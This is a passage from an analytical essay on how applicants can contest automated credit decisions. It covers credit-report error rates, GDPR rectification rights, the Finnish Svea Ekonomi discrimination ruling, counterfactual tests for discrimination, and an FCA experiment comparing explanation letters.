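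Huang and Grote conclude that the bank should show Aisha her record, ask her whether it is right, and rerun the application if it isn't. They say this guarantees that any error will be found. That is too optimistic, since people can overlook a wrong figure, but she no longer depends on getting an explanation that happens to reveal the error. To expose a wrong formula, the bank would have to show her the ratio it calculated as well as her debts and income.

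### How often credit files are wrong

Lenders get much of their information from credit bureaus, companies that collect records of people's debts and payments. The best evidence on errors in those records is an old study by the FTC, an American consumer-protection agency. The FTC asked a nationally representative sample to check their reports from the three national bureaus and dispute any errors. The study covered 1,001 people and 2,968 reports (Claims Journal, 2013). After a dispute, 20% of the participants had at least one report changed and 13% had a different credit score. Only 5% of participants, roughly a quarter of those with a changed report, had errors that might affect whether they got credit or on what terms.

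Newer surveys give higher figures, but they count the errors people say they found. In Consumer Reports' *Credit Checkup* (2024), 44% of the Americans who managed to check their reports found an error, and 27% found one about their debts. The participants were more than 4,000 volunteers, and Consumer Reports warns that they were not nationally representative. Which?'s *Credit reports mistakes widespread* covers a representative British survey from July 2024, in which 32% of those who had checked their report in the past five years found a mistake. Only 25% of the public had checked, and people who suspect a problem are presumably more likely to do so.

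In Germany, the credit bureau SCHUFA told researchers that 31% of the individual queries it received in 2023 concerned negative entries. Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, a science news service, reports that 15% of those complaints were justified and led SCHUFA to correct its data. The 15% figure can't be compared with the others, because it covers only people who complained, and SCHUFA itself judged which complaints were justified.

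### How disputes end

People who find a mistake in their credit file often don't get it corrected. Royal London's *Over nine million UK adults could have mistakes on their credit files* reports that, of the people who found a mistake, 25% tried and failed to have it corrected and 18% didn't try.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), an American regulator, passes complaints on to companies and publishes the results. According to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026), the CFPB received about 5.8 million complaints about credit and other consumer reports in 2025. Of the complaints it forwarded, companies closed 40% with non-monetary relief, such as a corrected entry, and 51% with only an explanation. Most of the rest got an administrative response, for instance because the company suspected fraud. Fewer than 5.8 million people complained, because one person can complain about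 several companies at once, and firms that charge for "credit repair" also use the system.

The average combines very different rates across bureaus. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, analysed the complaints up to February 2026 and found that Experian had resolved nearly 20% in the consumer's favour in 2024 but less than 1% in 2025. TransUnion's rate had roughly halved by October 2025. Equifax, which had just agreed with the CFPB to reform how it handles disputes, showed no similar decline. ProPublica links the declines to the government's weakening of the CFPB, while the bureaus say that many complaints are illegitimate. The outcomes of disputes sent directly to the bureaus aren't public.

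One of ProPublica's cases shows how much this can differ from the situation in Theorem 5. Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, lost about 85 points from her credit score over a $240,000 student loan that belonged to her ex-husband. She disputed it twice with the bureaus and then complained through the CFPB. All three bureaus replied that they had verified the debt as hers. Her next dispute included a letter in which the loan's account manager said she was not responsible. TransUnion replied by postcard that it did not believe the request came from her. She sued in January 2026.

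Sheppard's proof is about as good as anyone could want, so the obstacle is getting someone to read it. ProPublica reports that TransUnion had 171 workers in 2021 for disputes covering 38 million items, or about 220,000 items per worker, though the company says it has since added staff. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) found that bureaus had sent some nearly identical replies more than 1,000 times. By mid-2025, all three bureaus took over 50 days on average to respond, which is a long time for someone trying to buy a house.

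The theorem's condition that the applicant "can prove" her true features also doesn't specify who has to prove what. American law requires a bureau to remove information it can't verify. The National Consumer Law Center's *What States Can Do Stop Credit Reporting Abuses* (2026), a brief from an advocacy group, argues that courts have nonetheless put the burden of proof on consumers. In a Florida case it describes, a thief pleaded guilty to identity theft, but the bureau and the card lender kept the fraudulent debt on the victim's report. The court sided with them.

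### The right to rectification

In the EU, Article 16 of the GDPR gives a person the right to have inaccurate data about her corrected "without undue delay". She can also have incomplete data completed, depending on what the company uses the data for, and can add a supplementary statement. The right applies to lenders and credit bureaus, whether a person or a program made the decision.

Other articles make it more useful. Article 15 lets her obtain a copy of her data to check for errors. Article 12 normally gives the company a month to act on her request, with up to two more for complicated ones. Article 18 lets her restrict the use of a disputed entry while the company checks it. Article 19 generally requires a company that corrects an entry to inform everyone it sent the data to, which matters when a bureau has passed the same mistake to several banks. Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg, a German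 consumer advice centre, recommends contacting the bureau directly and avoiding firms that offer to do this for her.

Freiesleben and colleagues make a legal argument for showing applicants their data. They base it on Recital 71, a part of the GDPR's preamble that calls for measures to correct inaccuracies and minimise errors. Articles 15 and 16 are a firmer basis because articles are binding, while recitals only guide their interpretation.

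But correcting the file under Article 16 doesn't change the decision. After the bank changes her recorded income from €2,000 to €3,000, she still has to get it to reconsider, either by contesting the refusal under Article 22, where that applies, or by making a new application. EU consumer-credit law requires lenders to base their decisions on accurate information, so the bank will find it hard to defend the old refusal.

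### Testing other inputs

An applicant who finds an error also needs to know whether it changed the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues propose what-if access, a limited right to enter altered inputs into the model and see its estimates. The applicant could enter an income of €3,000 and see whether the estimate crosses the threshold. If it does, she knows it is worth collecting payslips to prove her income.

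If a single error has been proven, the bank could correct it and rerun the application itself. What-if access is more useful when the applicant doesn't know which entry to question. She can test ten doubtful entries one at a time with ten queries, but two errors may matter only in combination, and testing every pair would take another 45 queries.

Huang and Grote similarly propose that the applicant choose several counterfactuals to test. This protects her from a lender that picks only the explanations that suit it, which Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call "explanation hacking". Since she may not know what to ask, Huang and Grote would also provide case workers with legal, statistical and subject knowledge. They compare her to a patient with an unexplained headache, who knows her own habits but can't tell which is relevant until a doctor asks the right questions.

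One objection is that people could use the answers to copy the model, though how easily they could do this depends on what the lender reveals. In a common kind of credit model, logistic regression, the logarithm of the estimated odds of repayment is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. With 20 features, the formula has 21 unknown numbers, so 21 well-chosen, unrounded estimates would be enough to work it out. Answering only "approve" or "refuse" would reveal much less, and a more complex model would take far more queries to copy. Limiting each applicant's queries helps, but several people could pool their answers.

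The answers could also reveal personal data about past borrowers. In the unlimited tree trained on the German loans, each group normally contains only good or only bad loans, so anyone who knew all 20 features of a borrower in the training data could enter them and learn whether he had repaid. Huang and Grote note that protecting privacy requires limiting the number of queries, which also lowers an applicant's chance of finding what she needs. They would balance the two according to what is at stake. With a model like this tree, however, one query would be enough to reveal whether a borrower had repaid, so the lender would also have to restrict which inputs people may test.

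Another worry is that someone who knows how the model works can game it by changing whatever it rewards without becoming a safer borrower. Huang and Grote warn that privileged people are better placed to do this. But gaming is mainly a problem for future applications. To overturn a past refusal because of a data error, the applicant has to prove what was true at the time, and knowing how the model works doesn't change that.

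Case workers would be the main expense. Huang and Grote also acknowledge the complaint that all this would demand more openness from automated lenders than we expect of other institutions. That complaint and the worry about business secrets apply most strongly to open-ended querying. A bank that shows an applicant her own file and reruns the decision with proven corrections reveals little and needs hardly any staff time, and this would be enough for Aisha.

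An applicant with what-if access still has to trust the lender, which runs the model and may refuse queries it considers irrelevant. An auditor would have to check that the answers come from the same model that made the decision.

### Facts the model doesn't use

A file can be accurate and still leave out something important. Freiesleben and colleagues use the term "overruling evidence" for a fact outside the model's features that changes the correct decision when it is counted. With such evidence, a refusal that is correct given the recorded features can be incorrect given everything known about the applicant.

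They give the example of a student whom a professor accuses of cheating. She can produce drafts, handwritten notes or a version history to show that she wrote the text herself. Suppose a program estimates a 95% chance that she cheated, and the school acts on anything above 90%. That means odds of 19 to 1 that she cheated. If honest students are 50 times as likely as cheats to have a version history like hers, the odds become 19 to 50, and the chance that she cheated falls to about 28%.

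The same calculation shows how strong an applicant's evidence has to be. To raise a repayment probability of 0.73 above a threshold of 0.80, she needs a fact that, among people with her recorded features, is about 1.5 times as common in those who repay as in those who default. An applicant at 0.20 would need a fact more than 16 times as common. Overruling evidence is therefore most promising for applicants who narrowly missed the threshold.

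According to Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg, SCHUFA's score doesn't distinguish between someone who requests three loan offers in a short time because he is close to financial ruin and someone who does so to compare rates. SCHUFA introduced a separate category for rate comparisons that doesn't affect the score, but banks hardly use it. An applicant who had kept her correspondence could show that she was comparing rates.

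In Huang and Grote's example, a hospital's model classifies Yaojun, a vegan, as at high risk of chronic fatigue. If the model is 95% accurate, they say, he has to argue that he is probably among the 5% it gets wrong. His thalassemia, an inherited blood disorder, undermines the reason for the prediction, since he is unlikely to be short of iron. But thalassemia can itself cause anaemia and fatigue, so the prediction may still be right. Similarly, an applicant who disproves one reason for a refusal still has to show that her overall probability of repayment is above the threshold.

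Freiesleben and colleagues point out that this reverses the usual roles. The lender rarely has a model that can take account of a landlord's letter, so the applicant has to explain why the letter changes her chances of repaying enough to change the decision, and the two sides negotiate. Freiesleben and colleagues connect her right to submit such evidence with Article 22 of the GDPR, which lets her express her point of view. A supplementary statement under Article 16 may also help, but it achieves little if the model can't read it and no person does. Some applicants have no such evidence, such as one who will repay only because she will win the lottery, which nobody could show in advance.

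### More evidence can mean more errors

A lender could answer that it applies the same features to everyone and has no reason to consider anything else. Freiesleben and colleagues reply with the Principle of Total Evidence, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap stated in 1947. Under this principle, people should base their beliefs on all the evidence available to them.

Theorem 6 is meant to support the principle. It compares two lenders. The first knows the true probability of repayment given its usual features, and the second also knows how further evidence changes that probability. A decision is normatively incorrect if the lender refuses someone who would repay or approves someone who would default. According to the theorem, the second lender can expect to make no more of these incorrect decisions than the first.

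The proof assumes that applying the threshold to the true probabilities gives the fewest possible errors. That is true at a threshold of 0.5, where the lender always predicts the more likely outcome, but it can fail at any other threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.2, which makes sense if a wrong refusal is four times as bad as a wrong approval. The lender has 200 applicants with a 15% chance of repaying. New evidence then splits them into two groups of 100, with chances of 25% and 5%.

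| | Without the new evidence | With the new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Refuse all 200 | Approve the 25% group, refuse the 5% group |
| Wrong refusals | 30 | 5 |
| Wrong approvals | 0 | 75 |
| Share of decisions that are wrong | 15% | 40% |
| Average loss per applicant | 0.60 | 0.475 |

The lender makes far more errors but loses less, because it makes fewer of the expensive ones. The theorem becomes correct at every threshold if we weight each error by its cost. A lender can always ignore extra evidence and decide as before, so the best use of that evidence can't increase its expected loss.

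The correction matters for ordinary lenders too. Suppose a lender requires an 80% chance of repayment and approves 200 applicants who each have an 85% chance. New evidence splits them evenly into groups with 75% and 95% chances, so the lender now refuses the first group. Its errors rise from 30 to 80, of which 75 are refusals of people who would have repaid. If a repaid loan earns 10 and a default costs 40, the lender's profit still rises from 500 to 750, so the principle benefits the lender here even though it harms most of the people it affects.

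Someone contesting a refusal is in a better position. At a threshold of 0.80, new evidence reverses a refusal only if it raises the applicant's probability of repayment above 0.80, and approving such people produces fewer errors than refusing them. Suppose the lender refuses 100 applicants who each have a 70% chance of repaying, so 70 of the refusals are wrong. If half of them can show that they paid their rent on time, and their chance of repaying is really 90%, the lender should approve those 50. The other half then have a 50% chance, and the lender still refuses them. Its errors fall from 70 to 30, made up of 5 approved applicants who don't repay and 25 refused applicants who would have.

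## A man refused credit because of his sex, language and address

The arguments so far all depend on how likely the applicant was to repay. In 2018 a Finnish tribunal ruled in favour of a man who was refused credit by a lender that would have approved him if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. The tribunal did not have to establish whether he would have repaid.

### The refusal and the ruling

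In July 2015 the man tried to buy building materials online on credit, and the lender, Svea Ekonomi, refused him. AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* describes him as a Finnish speaker in his thirties from a sparsely populated rural area. He had no payment defaults in the lender's records or the credit register, and the lender did not check his income.

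The decision therefore depended on a score from an outside company. Its system calculated the percentage of people in various population groups with a poor credit history, and gave fewer points to people in groups where this was common. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2024) sets out how each characteristic affected him.

| If he had been | Effect on his application |
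|---|---|
| A woman | Enough points for the credit |
| A native speaker of Swedish | Enough points for the credit |
| At least 51, instead of 31 to 40 | Enough points for the credit |
| Living in a population centre | More points |

The system scored addresses by dividing residential areas into a grid. Too few people lived in the man's area to yield statistically significant information, so the system gave him the lowest score for that area.

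When he asked for reasons, Svea Ekonomi first said it didn't have to give any, then said it had relied on a statistical score. He complained to the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, who investigated for more than a year before taking the case to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal. On 21 March 2018, in decision 216/2017, the tribunal prohibited the lender from continuing the practice. According to Equinet's *Algorithms in credit scoring* (2021), a summary from the network of European equality bodies, the tribunal found direct multiple discrimination and set a fine of €100,000, payable if the lender didn't change its policy within six months.

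The lender's country manager told the Finnish news outlet MTV Uutiset that the company always based its decisions on an overall assessment, that such scoring was very common, and that the company would appeal. The company never appealed, so the ruling is final.

A year later another Finnish authority, the Data Protection Ombudsman, ruled against the same lender. The complainant was an 83-year-old who had also bought building supplies, and GDPR Register, a software company's blog, reports that his age had led to an automatic rejection. The ombudsman held that the lender's online credit service made automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. JD Supra, a legal news service, reports that the order gave the lender 30 days to start telling applicants the reasons for its decisions and the logic behind them. *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*, a notice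 from the EU's data-protection board (EDPB), adds that the complainant was to receive this information too.

### Why the lender could not blame the other decision

A lender could defend refusing the German applicant 1,344 marks by saying that its approval at 1,382 marks was the mistake. Svea Ekonomi could not defend its refusal this way, because even if it said it should also have refused the woman, it would still be admitting that it refused the man because of his sex.

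A lender may consider loan size and income, so if two applicants who differ only in one of these get different decisions, we can't tell whether the lender made an error without knowing something about who repays. We don't need to know this when the applicants differ only in sex, because different decisions then show that the lender used sex, which is wrong in itself.

This remains true even if the lender's statistics are perfect. Suppose that the lender requires an 80% chance of repayment, and that among people with the applicant's other features, 76% of men and 86% of women would repay. If sex is one of the recorded features, refusing the men and approving the women is epistemically correct. It is still direct discrimination, and Sargeant and Magnusson explain that the law generally forbids this even when the groups differ in risk. For example, insurers in the EU have had to stop charging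 men and women different premiums, however good their data.

Sargeant and Magnusson also criticise the Finnish score as a poor model, because it left out income, debts and other facts relevant to repayment. That criticism is fair, but the complaint about sex doesn't depend on it, because a more accurate model that gave men fewer points would be open to the same complaint.

Winning the complaint doesn't guarantee the loan. In the example above, a lender that stops using sex must treat men and women as one group. If equal numbers of each apply, 81% would repay and the lender approves everyone. If twice as many men as women apply, only 79% would repay and the lender refuses everyone. The man is then no better off, and women who would have got the loan lose it. Andreeva and Matuszyk (2019), in *The law of equal opportunities or unintended consequences*, also caution that banning the use of gender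 in credit decisions does not necessarily benefit women.

So the comparison means the lender can no longer rely on the refusal, but the applicant is owed only a fresh decision that ignores his sex. According to Equinet, the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman asked for a ban on the practice and a fine to enforce it, but did not ask for the man to be given credit. A fresh decision would have needed new information, because without the four characteristics the lender knew little about him except that he had never defaulted.

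### The tribunal's other objection

The tribunal also objected that nobody had assessed the man individually. In its view, the law required the lender to look at his own credit behaviour, credit history, income and assets, and did not allow a credit decision based solely on a model of how other people behave.

This is a separate ground, and it would have helped him even if the lender would also have refused a Swedish-speaking woman who was otherwise like him. But the distinction behind it is less clear than it looks, because a model that predicts repayment from income also relies on how other people with that income behaved. The difference is that his income limits what he can repay, whereas his first language shows only which group he belongs to.

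The ruling also leaves some doubt about models that give protected characteristics only a little weight. The ombudsman, Kirsi Pimiä, told MTV Uutiset that asking an applicant's sex is not a problem in itself, but that a decision should not rest mainly on such characteristics. Yet a single point for sex could decide the outcome for someone just below the threshold, even if the rest of the score came from income and debts. That applicant could make the same comparison as the Finnish man, and would have a good case because the tribunal accepted that European law prohibits using sex as an actuarial factor in financial services.

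Age is less clear-cut. The tribunal thought a lender might be justified in considering it, mainly for young applicants, but not for a man of this age. British law allows financial firms to use age when pricing risk. An applicant who would have passed if he were 51 therefore has to argue about whether the lender may use age in his case, while one who would have passed if he were a woman doesn't have to argue about whether it may use sex.

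### The useful comparison may not be the closest

By the usual measures of distance, a woman with the same file is far from the Finnish man. If half of all applicants are women and the lender records sex as 0 or 1, changing it moves an applicant two standard deviations. The German applicant's 38 marks were about a seventieth of one standard deviation, so the woman is about 140 times as far away. A search for the smallest change that leads to approval would probably report a change to something other than sex.

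Huang and Grote argue that this shouldn't matter. In their example, a model rejects a job applicant, Kenji, who would have succeeded with one more year of experience. That is the smallest change, but he would also have succeeded if he had been white. They think he is entitled to rely on the second fact, since any measure of the "smallest" change is open to dispute. More generally, they argue that a more distant counterfactual counts if the decision-maker may not use the changed feature and the result is robust enough to justify a review.

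Explanations written as advice are especially unlikely to help. Good advice is about things a person can change, and he usually can't change the features a lender is forbidden to use, such as his sex or ethnicity. A lender could therefore give every refused applicant accurate and useful advice without mentioning that it scores men and women differently.

Comparing oneself with a real person is harder than changing only the entry for sex in a scoring system, because two real borrowers usually differ in much besides sex. A Danish woman complained that a bank had refused her a mortgage although it had lent to her ex-husband, who earned less, to take over their more expensive former home. The Danish equal-treatment board, Ligebehandlingsnævnet (2022), rejected her complaint. She and her ex-husband differed in at least their incomes and the houses they wanted.

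### When only a combination changes the result

The Finnish man would have passed if any one of three characteristics had been different. For other applicants, two may have to be different at once. Huang and Grote describe a model that rejects a woman who isn't white. It would still reject her if she were white or if she were a man, but would accept her if she were a white man. They consider her acceptance as a white man enough for a complaint of discrimination.

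This can happen because a lender discriminates so heavily that changing one characteristic at a time doesn't reveal it. Suppose an applicant needs 50 points and would have 55 if the lender ignored his sex and language. A lender that takes off four points for each leaves him with 47. Changing either characteristic raises his score to 51, which exposes the discrimination. A second lender takes off eight points for each and leaves him with 39. Changing either characteristic raises his score only to 47, so he is still refused, and neither his sex nor his language appears to have made a difference. The discrimination shows only when both are changed, which raises his score to 55.

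To rule out discrimination, someone also has to check the combinations of characteristics, and Huang and Grote point out that their number grows exponentially. With two yes-or-no characteristics there are three alternatives to the applicant's own profile, with four there are 15, and with ten there are 1,023. Characteristics with more than two values, such as age, add still more. This is a serious problem for an applicant who has a limited number of queries or has to rely on the explanations the lender selects.

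The problem is much smaller for a lender that adds up points. An auditor who knows the points table can give the applicant the highest-scoring value of every forbidden characteristic. If the lender would refuse even that profile, it would refuse every other combination too. This shortcut doesn't work for a decision tree or any other model in which the effect of one characteristic depends on another.

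### What one applicant's case says about a group

Huang and Grote caution that a model that would have accepted a particular man if he had been a woman doesn't necessarily disadvantage men in general. Suppose a lender refuses ten men whom it would have approved as women, and ten women whom it would have approved as men. Its approval rates for men and women could be identical, but all 20 applicants would still have a complaint.

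The Finnish evidence also applied to other men because of how the score worked. If a system gives every man fewer points for his sex than it gives every woman, a comparison for one man reveals a rule that applies to all men. The rule would change the decision only for men close enough to the threshold, but the lender was applying it to the rest as well.

### Proxies and "all else equal"

A lender can remove sex from its model and still disadvantage men through a proxy, a feature correlated with sex. Suppose Svea Ekonomi had scored the goods people were buying instead of their sex, and most buyers of building materials were men. No one could then test the refusal by changing the applicant's sex, because the model would not use it. Changing the goods might turn the refusal into an approval, but lenders are allowed to consider what a loan is for.

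Some proxies match a protected characteristic so exactly that British courts treat using them as direct discrimination. Sargeant and Magnusson's example is a state retirement age that differed for men and women. With a looser proxy, the applicant has to argue indirect discrimination by showing that an apparently neutral rule puts people like him at a particular disadvantage. The lender can then defend the rule as a proportionate way of pursuing a legitimate aim, such as getting its loans repaid.

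The applicant's own file can't show any of this. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020) points out in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* that a customer turned down by a bank's website can't see whether the site also turns down a disproportionate share of women. Sargeant and Magnusson propose comparing the model's errors instead. Among people with the same legitimate features, its estimates should be off by the same average amount for each protected group. But measuring those errors requires the true probabilities of repayment, which nobody knows.

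Scoring applicants by address can raise complaints of both direct and indirect discrimination. The Finnish ombudsman objected to it as direct discrimination, and MTV Uutiset reported that she was also concerned it would make indirect discrimination by ethnic origin possible.

Even when an applicant can identify the proxy, he may need facts about himself that other applicants lack. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected for low-skill jobs after a personality test. Knowing that a better test score would have got him an interview helps him, but he also has to show that his illness lowered the score and that it has little bearing on the work. Behm had reports from earlier jobs showing that he had performed well. Someone with the same score and the same counterfactual, but a worse work record, might be unable to make that case.

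Proxies also make it unclear what it means to change someone's sex "with all else equal". Changing the entry in a file is easy, but if the Finnish man had really been a woman, he might have had a different job and income. Huang and Grote acknowledge that the question is technically, metaphysically and legally complex. The tribunal could avoid the question because it only needed to know how many points the system gave to women. It didn't matter whether any Swedish-speaking woman with the same file lived in his area, since the complaint was about the lender's rule and not about how likely such a woman was to repay.

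This method fails if a lender uses income and women earn less because employers discriminate against them. Changing only the entry for sex on a woman's application leaves her lower income in place, so the decision stays the same. Changing her income too would show what she lost through her employer's discrimination, but not that the lender treated her differently from a man with the same income.

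## An experiment on whether consumers can spot a wrong credit decision

An ombudsman spent more than a year investigating the Finnish applicant's refusal, but most refused applicants have only the lender's letter and their own judgment. Researchers at the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain, tested how well people can spot a wrong credit decision by themselves (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025, *Credit where credit is due*). They showed 8,860 British adults a series of credit card decisions, some of them wrong, and compared four ways of explaining the decisions.

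### Five applications and four kinds of letter

Each participant judged the same five applications in random order. For each one, they saw a profile, which they were to treat as their own and as accurate, and a letter with the lender's decision. They knew that the lender had used an algorithm that could make errors. They could accept the decision, challenge it or answer "I don't know", and they earned money for each correct answer.

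The researchers based the decisions on a simple decision tree built from real credit files to predict whether someone would miss a payment within a year. The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) gives the details of each application.

| | Debt-collection accounts, last two years | Late payments, last two years | Credit paid off | Credit limit in use | Income | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
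| 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 11% | £40,000 | Correct approval |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 20% | 96% | £21,117 | Correct refusal |
| 3 | 0, recorded as 1 | 0 | 100% | 11% | £40,000 | Wrong refusal: incorrect data |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 11% | £180,000 | Wrong refusal: relied on one feature |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 2% | 80% | £280,000 | Wrong refusal: ignored income |

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four kinds of letter. The first listed all the data the lender held, with the average for past applicants and the source of each entry, but not which entries had mattered. The second listed only the features the tree had used, how important each was, and whether it had helped or hurt the application. The third added the averages and sources for those features. The fourth added the exact rule, which for application 4 was to reject anyone with more than 0.5 debt-collection accounts, meaning one or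 more. Every participant got some explanation, so the experiment can't show whether any of these letters is better than no explanation.

### The letter that explained least worked best

The table gives the share of participants who judged each decision correctly. The published figures differ by a point in places because of rounding.

| | All data held | Features used | Both | Both plus the rule |
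|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Correct approval | 96% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| 2. Correct refusal | 94% | 95% | 93% | 93% |
| 3. Incorrect data | 92% | 95% | 95% | 93% |
| 4. Relied on one feature | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| 5. Ignored income | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| All five | 82% | 80% | 79% | 75% |

The differences are small for the correct decisions and for the incorrect data, where the second and third letters helped slightly. They are large for the two errors in the tree's logic, where people did best with a plain list of the data and worst with the exact rule.

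The averages in the bottom row are less impressive than they look. Three of the four refusals were wrong, so someone who accepted the approval and challenged every refusal without reading the letters would have scored 80%. Real lenders presumably get far more of their refusals right. Suppose that one refusal in 20 is wrong and the three kinds of error are equally common. Of 1,000 people refused, 50 would have a good case, and about 37 of them would challenge after reading the first letter. Up to 57 of the 950 people whom the lender was right to refuse would also challenge. About 40% of the challenges would then be justified, which is a respectable rate if the lender uses challenges to decide which refusals to review. But the experiment's one correct refusal was an easy case, an applicant with four debt-collection accounts and a nearly exhausted credit limit. People just below a lender's threshold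 would find it harder to tell that their refusal was right.

### Checking the rule instead of questioning it

The last two columns differ only in whether the letter included the rule, so including it must have caused the fall from 71% to 59% on application 4. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who saw the rule checked whether the lender had followed it, not whether it was sensible. On application 4 the lender had followed it exactly. They also suggest that the second and third letters made the incorrect entry easier to spot because they had one entry to read instead of six. They call both ideas hypotheses because they did not design the experiment to test them.

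The first letter may also have done better partly because it was the only one that put the applicant's £180,000 income next to the average of £43,166. The other groups could see the income in the profile, but their letters didn't draw attention to it. This difference can't explain the harm done by the rule, because the third and fourth letters both left income out.

Application 5 is weaker evidence that explanations mislead people. The applicant earned £280,000 but had paid late once, had paid off 2% of her credit and was using 80% of her limit. A cautious lender might reasonably refuse her. The researchers classed the refusal as wrong because they judged that the tree would mispredict such a case. They acknowledge that lenders set their own criteria, and participants did not have a true probability of repayment or a threshold. Some who accepted the refusal after reading the rule may simply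 have found it convincing.

The rule for application 5 was also close to a counterfactual explanation. It applied only to people using more than 78% of their limit. Her limit was £2,000, so the rule would not have applied if she had owed £40 less, though the letter didn't show that the lender would then have approved her. An applicant looking for arbitrary treatment could have cited that £40 as evidence of it. Yet the participants who could see this margin were the least likely to challenge the decision.

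### Confidence and reasons

People liked the letters that made them worse at spotting wrong decisions. Accuracy fell from 82% with the first letter to 75% with the rule, but the share who thought they had enough information rose from 62% to about 78%, and the share who felt confident about disagreeing with a decision rose from 72% to about 76%. People were asked how confident they would feel to disagree "if you thought it was wrong", so the question measured their willingness to object more than their trust in their own judgment. Even so, a lender that asked its customers which letter they preferred would probably choose a letter that left them less able to spot mistakes.

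Noticing an error may not be enough either. According to every letter, the lender would reconsider only if the applicant gave a valid reason, so the researchers asked participants who challenged a decision to pick their reason from a list. On application 5, 61% of challengers with the first letter picked the intended reason, compared with 44% of those with the rule. Given the figures above, 31% of all participants with the first letter and 14% of all those with the rule both challenged the refusal and gave the right reason. Applicants who had to write their own objections would presumably do worse.

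On application 4, at most 19% of challengers in any group picked the intended reason, which was that the algorithm relied too heavily on one feature. Most of the others said that it had ignored important information, which is nearly the same objection, so the 19% figure is misleading.

### Errors in her own file and errors in the rule

Applicant 3's true details are identical to applicant 1's, and the lender approved applicant 1. Once she proves that she has no debt-collection account, the lender must, by Theorem 5, approve her too or abandon its own model. She doesn't need to know how it treats anyone else. The false debt-collection entry was also the error participants found most easily, and more than 90% challenged it whichever letter they had. That supports Huang and Grote's proposal to show applicants their records, although the task was easy because the letter always included the incorrect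 entry and participants had an accurate profile to compare it with.

In three of the four groups, applicant 4 got the same letter as applicant 3. The letter listed one debt-collection account as the most important feature and as a reason against approval. Like Anna and Ben, the two applicants have the same evidence from the lender but different claims. Applicant 3 has to correct her file, while applicant 4 has to argue that the lender correctly applied a bad rule.

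The lender used the same rule to refuse applicant 2 correctly and applicant 4 wrongly. Applicant 2 could truthfully complain that the rule leads to wrong refusals, but her own refusal would still be right. Her case is the closest in the experiment to a correct decision from a model that errs about others. However, her finances are very different from applicant 4's, and no letter mentioned errors about other people.

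The experiment therefore didn't test how people judge errors about applicants similar to them. To test this, researchers could correctly refuse a participant credit, show her a wrong decision about an almost identical applicant, and ask whether her own refusal was wrong. Many participants might well say that it was.

The experiment also didn't test appeals. Challenging a decision took one click, and nobody had to collect documents or persuade a reviewer. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that explanations combined with human intuition can't show that a decision about the applicant herself is wrong. The fact that 77% challenged application 4 doesn't refute this, because they only had to suspect, not prove, that someone earning £180,000 would repay.

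### What people want before they contest a decision

Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes to tourists. They based the interviews on a system, designed for the city of Amsterdam, that estimates whether a reported home is an illegal holiday rental. As of January 2024, the city had not put it into use. Each interviewee read a mock letter that accused them of illegal renting and mentioned penalties of up to €21,750, then saw how much each feature, such as the street (+3.87), had added to their risk score.

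They all wanted to know first why the system had picked them out, which the scores didn't explain. "Don't give me these numbers," one said. They wanted to hear what they had done wrong so that they could accept it or show a licence. Only a few, who had experience of fairness in AI, saw a use for the scores.

Interviewees generally wanted to settle their own case before questioning the system. Some questioned the system when they imagined that they had never rented out the home, since it is hard to document something that didn't happen. They thought such a challenge would work better if people brought it together, and some suggested basing it on similar cases in which the system had repeatedly made the same error. This is a sensible use for errors about other people, because a group can use them to get a model changed without showing that the decision about each member was wrong.

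Many also wanted help from an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge, much like Huang and Grote's case workers, who might know of similar cases. But all the interviewees had university degrees, and a few said they wouldn't have read the information about the system outside the interview. Harvard CRCS's *Contestability on the Margins*, a summary of research on public services in the United States and India, describes people in a weaker position. They needed more than an explanation of why they had been turned down, because some were afraid to contest the decision or had no access to legal knowledge.

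People may also want an appeal for reasons other than correcting errors. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, had 1,919 American job seekers choose eight times between two imaginary hiring systems. They were about 16 percentage points more likely to choose a system if it offered human review after a rejection. Review mattered about equally whether the system wrongly rejected 10% or 30% of qualified applicants, but it should have mattered much more at 30% if people valued it only for correcting mistakes.

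This fits the view that even Anna, whose refusal is correct, has reason to want a hearing. But Wang and colleagues point out that people may doubt that an appeal would work in a system that makes many errors, and this doubt would hide any extra value they saw in having errors corrected. The choices were also hypothetical, and the appeals cost nothing.

In *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) suggest that people prefer human reviewers to algorithmic ones because they expect a human to be easier to influence. They found the preference to be stronger among people who like to be in control of their lives.

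### Would a reviewer reverse the decision?

None of these studies measured how often human reviewers reverse an automated decision. Wang and colleagues cite research in which reviewers deferred to the recommendation they were supposed to check, and other research in which reviewers made decisions less accurate by intervening. In Lee and colleagues' study, admissions officers did not simply follow the score they saw, but they were making initial decisions, not reviewing refusals.

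A reversal rate would be hard to interpret anyway. Even perfect reviewers would reverse few refusals by a lender as accurate as Clara's, so a low rate can mean that the model is good or that the reviewers approve whatever it does. The rate can also change while the model and the files stay the same. Experian's rate of resolving complaints in the consumer's favour fell steeply within a year, and its files are very unlikely to have improved enough to explain the drop.

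A lender could learn more by testing its reviewers the way Belton and colleagues tested consumers. It could take applications it had correctly approved, add a false debt to copies of the files so that the model refused them, and mix these refusals into the reviewers' usual work. The share of these refusals that the reviewers reversed would show how often they catch such errors, provided they had the documents to check each entry.

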